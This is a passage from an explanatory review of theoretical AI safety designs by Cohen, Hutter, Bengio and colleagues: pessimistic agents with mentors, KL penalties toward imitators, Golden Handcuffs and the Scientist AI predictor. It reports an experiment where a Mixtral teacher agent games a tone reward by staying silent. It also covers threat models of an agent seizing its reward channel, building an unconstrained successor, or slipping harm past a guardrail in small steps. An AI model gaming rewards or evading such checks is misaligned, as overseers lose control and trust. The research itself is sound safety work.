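The bound requires β to be very close to 1 when w(μ) is small. If the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe and the event another 30, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about 2^(−1,037) of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over.

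The agent needs a mentor because its pessimism keeps it from exploring. At each step, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's policy has an estimated value of 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

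Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they give no rate for either. The mentor has to avoid causing catastrophes but does not have to recognise them.

The safety theorem concerns who takes the last step towards an event. In another of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an outside observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, this would probably never happen. When β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, the mentor will probably be the one to choose the decisive heads, by an ordinary coin flip after a long run of the agent's choices. A human mentor could likewise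 complete a harmful sequence without intending harm.

Pessimism also makes the agent miss useful discoveries. The agent treats the first use of a new drug like any other unprecedented event and leaves it to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when its set of models is very simple. A trained network has no explicit list of weighted world models, so engineers would need a substitute for M(β) that reliably includes the threatening companions.

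### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models have often relied on another kind of caution. They train a base model to predict human text, then improve a copy of it with rewards while penalising the copy for moving too far from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the copy is than the base model to take an action, averaged over the copy's actions. If the base model takes an action one time in a thousand and the copy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

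*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. When the penalty has a strength of one, the policy's probability for each output is the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the output's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Small probabilities in the base model can therefore matter a great deal. An output with a base probability of 0.1% and a reward 10 points above all the others ends up with a probability of 96%.

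Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a base model that is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts a trusted person using the universal prior. Training makes the imitator give some probability to everything the person does, but it can still give some to things the person would never do. If the person would never unplug the keyboard but the imitator gives unplugging it a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that always unplugs it has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the person.

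Their main theorem concerns an agent that has just seen an event E with no precedent. For any target below the best achievable expected utility, some policy exceeds the target and has a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

where K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the utility function and for recognising the event. The number s is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave the history, and one can often choose the target so that s is simple. The constant d covers a search procedure and a few fixed instructions.

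The proof pairs each model of the person with a second one, which behaves identically until E and then searches for actions that bring high utility. If the additional code takes Δ bits, the second model has at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight, and it keeps that share until E because no earlier data can separate the two. After E, the imitator assigns the high-utility policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), so the agent can follow that policy with certainty while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits. An untested hypothesis about what follows a new event prevents harm in the pessimistic agent, but here a hypothesis of the same form allows the agent to do something the person would never do.

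The bound does not grow with the agent's lifetime. If Δ is 60 bits, the whole departure adds at most about 42 nats of divergence, an average of 0.00004 nats per action over a million actions. Developers who watched only that average would hardly notice the departure.

More data about the person helps very little. As simple events occur, the simplest new event still to come takes longer to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They add that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

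### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on how positive another program rated the reply's tone. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent could depart from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

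With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silence takes up few tokens, so the agent could collect many rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

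A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behaviour differed more from that of human teachers than from that of the model that imitates them.

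GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

In longer episodes with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent in a larger share of its turns, although its average divergence per token was lower. This fits the prediction that total divergence matters more than divergence per token.

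The experiment supports one half of the theory, that an imitator can give a simple, inhuman pattern enough probability for an agent to adopt it with little penalty. But the pattern in the experiment was silence, which is simple whether or not it maximises the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not confirmed the other half, that near-optimal policies are simple enough for an agent to adopt that easily. Taking over the reward channel would be a far more complicated pattern for a trained model to contain than silence.

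### An imitator that can decline to answer

Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It ranks models of the person by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. In this example, two equally likely models of a supervisor remain:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
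|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Return to the dock | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unplug the keyboard | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

If an agent's base model is the Bayesian imitator, the agent can make unplugging the keyboard certain while diverging from that model by only about 3 nats. If the base model is the pessimistic imitator, no finite divergence is enough. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

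If the true model of the person is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Staying close to the imitator is then at least as strict a requirement as staying close to the person. If α is below δ times the true model's prior weight, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The prior weight therefore matters as much as it did in 2020, because a person who takes many bits to describe requires a tiny α, which makes the imitator keep many models.

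The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum. The probability at step i could be 1/√i, for instance, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and about 830 in the next million. People therefore have to remain available for a long time. An agent tied to human behaviour may also never use abilities that no human has. Cohen and colleagues aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

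They know of no tractable way to build this imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend the obvious start, which is to train several networks and take the lowest probability. Networks trained on the same data might all overlook the same possibility, and one missing model is enough for the guarantee to fail.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and could lose a lot. If the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

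Let p be the probability, given the history, that every reward from now on will be −L. In all other cases the value is at most 1, so the agent can expect at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or less as soon as p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

The universal prior supplies such probabilities without any help from the designers. Take a program that reads the history and halts when some event first occurs, and combine it with any model that fits the data, adding the instruction to give −L from that moment on. The combination has predicted everything as well as the original model, so it still has its initial share of the weight. Just after a new event with a description of K(E) bits, p is therefore at least about 2^(−K(E)), reduced by a constant factor for the fixed instructions. If

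L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. While it is in control, its best available action is worth more than −1, and an action that completed the event would be worth less.

The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the theorem guarantees that the agent leaves at least the first 37 occurrences to the mentors. But a mentor who covers the camera to clean its lens sets a precedent, and the agent may later cover it for its own reasons unless the act still counts as new under a more specific description.

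The agent also learns from its mentors at random times. At step t it starts a stretch of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and these stretches slowly become longer. The agent explores only as a mentor would, unlike the universal agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which explores by taking random actions.

For any fixed margin ε, the number of steps among the first T on which the agent falls short of its best mentor by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Its average regret, or shortfall, therefore shrinks to zero. The expected number of times it hands over for safety is at most

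L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

over its whole life, where γ is the discount factor. The reason resembles that for the finite error bound in prediction. The agent never actually sees a negative reward, and each time it expects one soon, the models that predicted it lose weight. They have only a limited amount to lose.

These bounds improve on the 2020 results by depending less on w(μ), the prior weight of the true environment. The safety condition on L does not involve w(μ), and the handover bound involves only its logarithm. An environment of 1,000 bits therefore contributes a factor of 693 to the handover bound, whereas the 2020 theorem divided by 2^(−1,000). The reference machine still matters because C includes the length of the fixed instructions on that machine.

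If L is 999 and γ is 0.99, the agent may hand over for safety up to 69 million times in that environment. Guarding against an event for which K(E) + C is 40 bits raises L to about 10¹² and the limit to 8 × 10¹⁶ handovers, which would take over two billion years at one per second. The regret bound for an agent with one mentor contains a term of 4(L + 2)² · T^(2/3) · ln(1/w(μ)). Even if L is 999, this term exceeds the worst possible total regret until T is about 2 × 10²⁸. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better, but the theorems alone do not guarantee a useful agent within any practical time.

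Widening the range of rewards also makes threats more effective. Suppose the operators give 1 for action A and 0 for B, while simulators of the kind in the malign prior argument threaten −999 for A and give 0 for B. The agent chooses B if it assigns the simulators a probability above 0.1%. With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold was 50%. Such a threat need not trigger a handover, because B still looks acceptable.

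Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it cannot be the first to achieve a result that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors. Bolder mentors would help only if someone could establish that they were safe. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

The agent is uncomputable, and no procedure can always decide whether its trigger condition is met. Its designers hope that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction well enough for engineers to adapt the design, and note that others have trained networks to be pessimistic about rewards. But a network would have to assign a small, well-calibrated probability to the possibility that any simple event it has never seen would turn out badly. Ordinary training does little to produce such probabilities, because they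 never improve the network's predictions before the event happens.

### A predictor without a reward

The last design, called Scientist AI, removes the reward and most of the agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The target is the Bayesian posterior under a broad prior that favours short descriptions. Training never rewards or selects a network for what happens after people act on its answers.

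Before training, another program labels the data. It records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody communicated. If someone claims on a Flat Earth website that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record as a fact that they made the claim. The network has to treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation for why they made it. Similarly, a text in which a character fights to survive is evidence about its author, not an example for the network to imitate.

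A predictor without rewards avoids several earlier obstacles. It has no reward channel to seize, and nobody has to write a utility function for it. It does not explore, so it cannot fall into a trap by experimenting, and new data can correct a bad prior, as with any passive predictor.

A forecast can still change what it predicts. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published probability of an upward move is between ¼ and ¾, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor trained only for accuracy could steer the number towards 100. Bengio and colleagues require training to treat futures symmetrically if the past and the prior do not distinguish them. A predictor with this symmetry cannot favour 100 over −100. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and the requirement does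 not help if the prior already distinguishes two futures.

A separate guardrail uses the predictor to check its own answers. Designers describe a harmful event in words, and the system withholds any answer that would raise the predicted log-odds of that event by a set amount, α, or more. Increases below α can still add up. If α is 0.1 and a hundred answers each raise the log-odds by almost that much, the odds of harm grow about 22,000-fold, for example from one in a million to 2%. The safety argument therefore assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor matched the ideal posterior exactly.

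Its main theorem covers predictors that do not match it. At any point in training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share at any level of loss. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny. In their example, a chatbot harms a hundred people, which requires the guardrail to misjudge a hundred messages to each person, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10^(−20,000).

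The estimate assumes that errors are independent, though the theorem does not, and a single goal inside the network could produce all 10,000 errors together. Rarity alone also does not show that training will avoid dangerous networks. Networks that can translate French are vanishingly rare among random ones too, and training finds them because its objective rewards translation. The argument therefore depends mostly on C, that is, on the objective not favouring dangerous networks, even by accident. Removing rewards for consequences makes this more plausible, but the theorem assumes a bound on C rather than deriving one.

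The posterior might also be malign. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a hidden malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, the predictor would forecast the harm that agent would do, and the guardrail would withhold the answer. This works if the agent is within the predicted world. But simulators who controlled the output of their hypothesis could also make it predict that no harm would follow.

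The two hypotheses about the magic box have a counterpart here. "The floor is clean" might come to mean that the floor is clean, or that an instrument would record it as clean. Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to be favored because it explains paraphrases, measurements and reports from many sources at once, so any other meaning would need a longer description. Varied data should help, but data from instruments can't rule out a meaning that agrees with all of those instruments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their paper only partly solves the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.

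The design rules out learning by trial and error, because training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes. Other software can use the predictor to choose experiments or vet an ordinary agent's plans, but the theorem does not cover the safety of the combined system. The design also calls for training a network from scratch on labelled data, rather than adapting an existing language model, and nobody has yet specified a complete labelling procedure.

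No one can calculate C or R for a real network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but the search could not prove that claim even if it found none.
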